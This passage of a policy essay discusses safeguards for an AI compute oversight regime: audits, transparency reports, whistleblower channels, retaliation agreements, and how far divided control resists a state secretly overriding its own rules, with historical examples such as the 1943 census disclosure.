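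Outside audits can also become a formality. Dudley and Burke (2026) found in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* that government reviewers could not vouch for the security of a major Microsoft cloud product because the company had not fully explained how it protected data. The government authorised it anyway. An auditor of a compute regime would need the power to block access to the database, and should not be paid by the organisation it audits.

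Transparency reports, in which companies or agencies publish how many data requests they receive or make, restrain agencies that care about public opinion. They can't include information the law keeps secret. In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments were demanding data about phone notifications from Apple and Google. Apple said the US government had barred it from disclosing these demands, and it added them to its reports only after they became public knowledge. A compute regulator could publish how often it shared records with other agencies and for what purpose. But because there are only a few large developers, even a count might reveal which one was under investigation.

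Employees often know about misuse long before auditors do. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme mainly to expose providers that collude with developers, but officials and inspectors would need one too, and most protections are weakest for them. The EU's whistleblower directive, for example, leaves national security to the member states.

The same act can be both whistleblowing and a serious leak. Natalie Edwards, an official in the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, gave a journalist many confidential suspicious activity reports, and in 2021 a court sentenced her to six months in prison. Her leak helped expose failures at large banks, but it also revealed reports on customers who had not been convicted of anything. A compute regime could reduce this problem by letting staff take complaints to a panel whose members come from several countries and are cleared to see the evidence.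 The panel would have to be independent of the regime's head, who may be the subject of the complaint.

States could also agree in advance how to retaliate. A government whose inspector copied secrets might lose its inspection rights for two years and forfeit a deposit. In the earlier illustration, a party that stood to gain 10 from misuse and lose 18 if caught would be deterred only if the chance of detection was at least 56%. If the penalty added another 10 to the loss, a chance of about 36% (10/28) would be enough. The accused state would dispute the facts, so the agreement has to specify who decides whether misuse occurred. A state that can veto that decision has little reason to fear the penalty.

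### When a state secretly overrides its own rules

The central objection to all these rules is that the state that makes them can secretly break them. It can order an official to ignore a purpose limit, a provider to hand over a file, or an auditor to overlook a breach, and forbid all three to mention it. The usual reply is that breaking the rules becomes harder when control is divided among several parties and breaches are made visible. How well these measures work depends on who enforces each safeguard.

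| Safeguard | Main enforcer | Whom it restrains best | What a secret state order can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields and short retention | Legislature and courts | Regulators and hackers | Nothing about deleted data, but it can require new collection |
| Purpose limits | Courts and internal watchdogs | Individual officials | Override the limit under a broader law |
| Separate cloud and AI businesses | Competition authorities | Providers | Go straight to the cloud business |
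| Vetting and nationality rules | Employers and security agencies | Foreign intelligence services | Use the approved staff |
| Managed access | The inspected party | Inspectors and the states behind them | Little, because the inspectors never see the secret |
| Outside audit of logs | Auditors | Insiders and regulators | Silence an auditor within the state's reach |

Managed access is the most reliable limit because the potential victim enforces it. Dividing control works when the bodies that share it are in different jurisdictions. For example, a German body could keep the names of German developers while an American regulator saw only code numbers and usage totals. A secret American order would then reveal less, though an analyst could guess which developers had the largest totals. Splitting control between two agencies of the same government would offer little protection, as with the Clipper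 chip, whose keys were split this way.

The risk of issuing a secret order also depends on how many people must know about it. If each of 50 people independently had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be about 39% in the first year and 92% within five. With only five people, it would be about 5% in the first year. The reply is therefore convincing for a programme of reading many developers' files for years, but much weaker for a one-time copy of a model's weights, which a handful of people could make in a night.

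War can weaken safeguards against misuse. US law required census answers to stay confidential until Congress lifted that protection in 1942. The following year, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Historians found proof only in 2007, too late for exposure to deter anyone involved.
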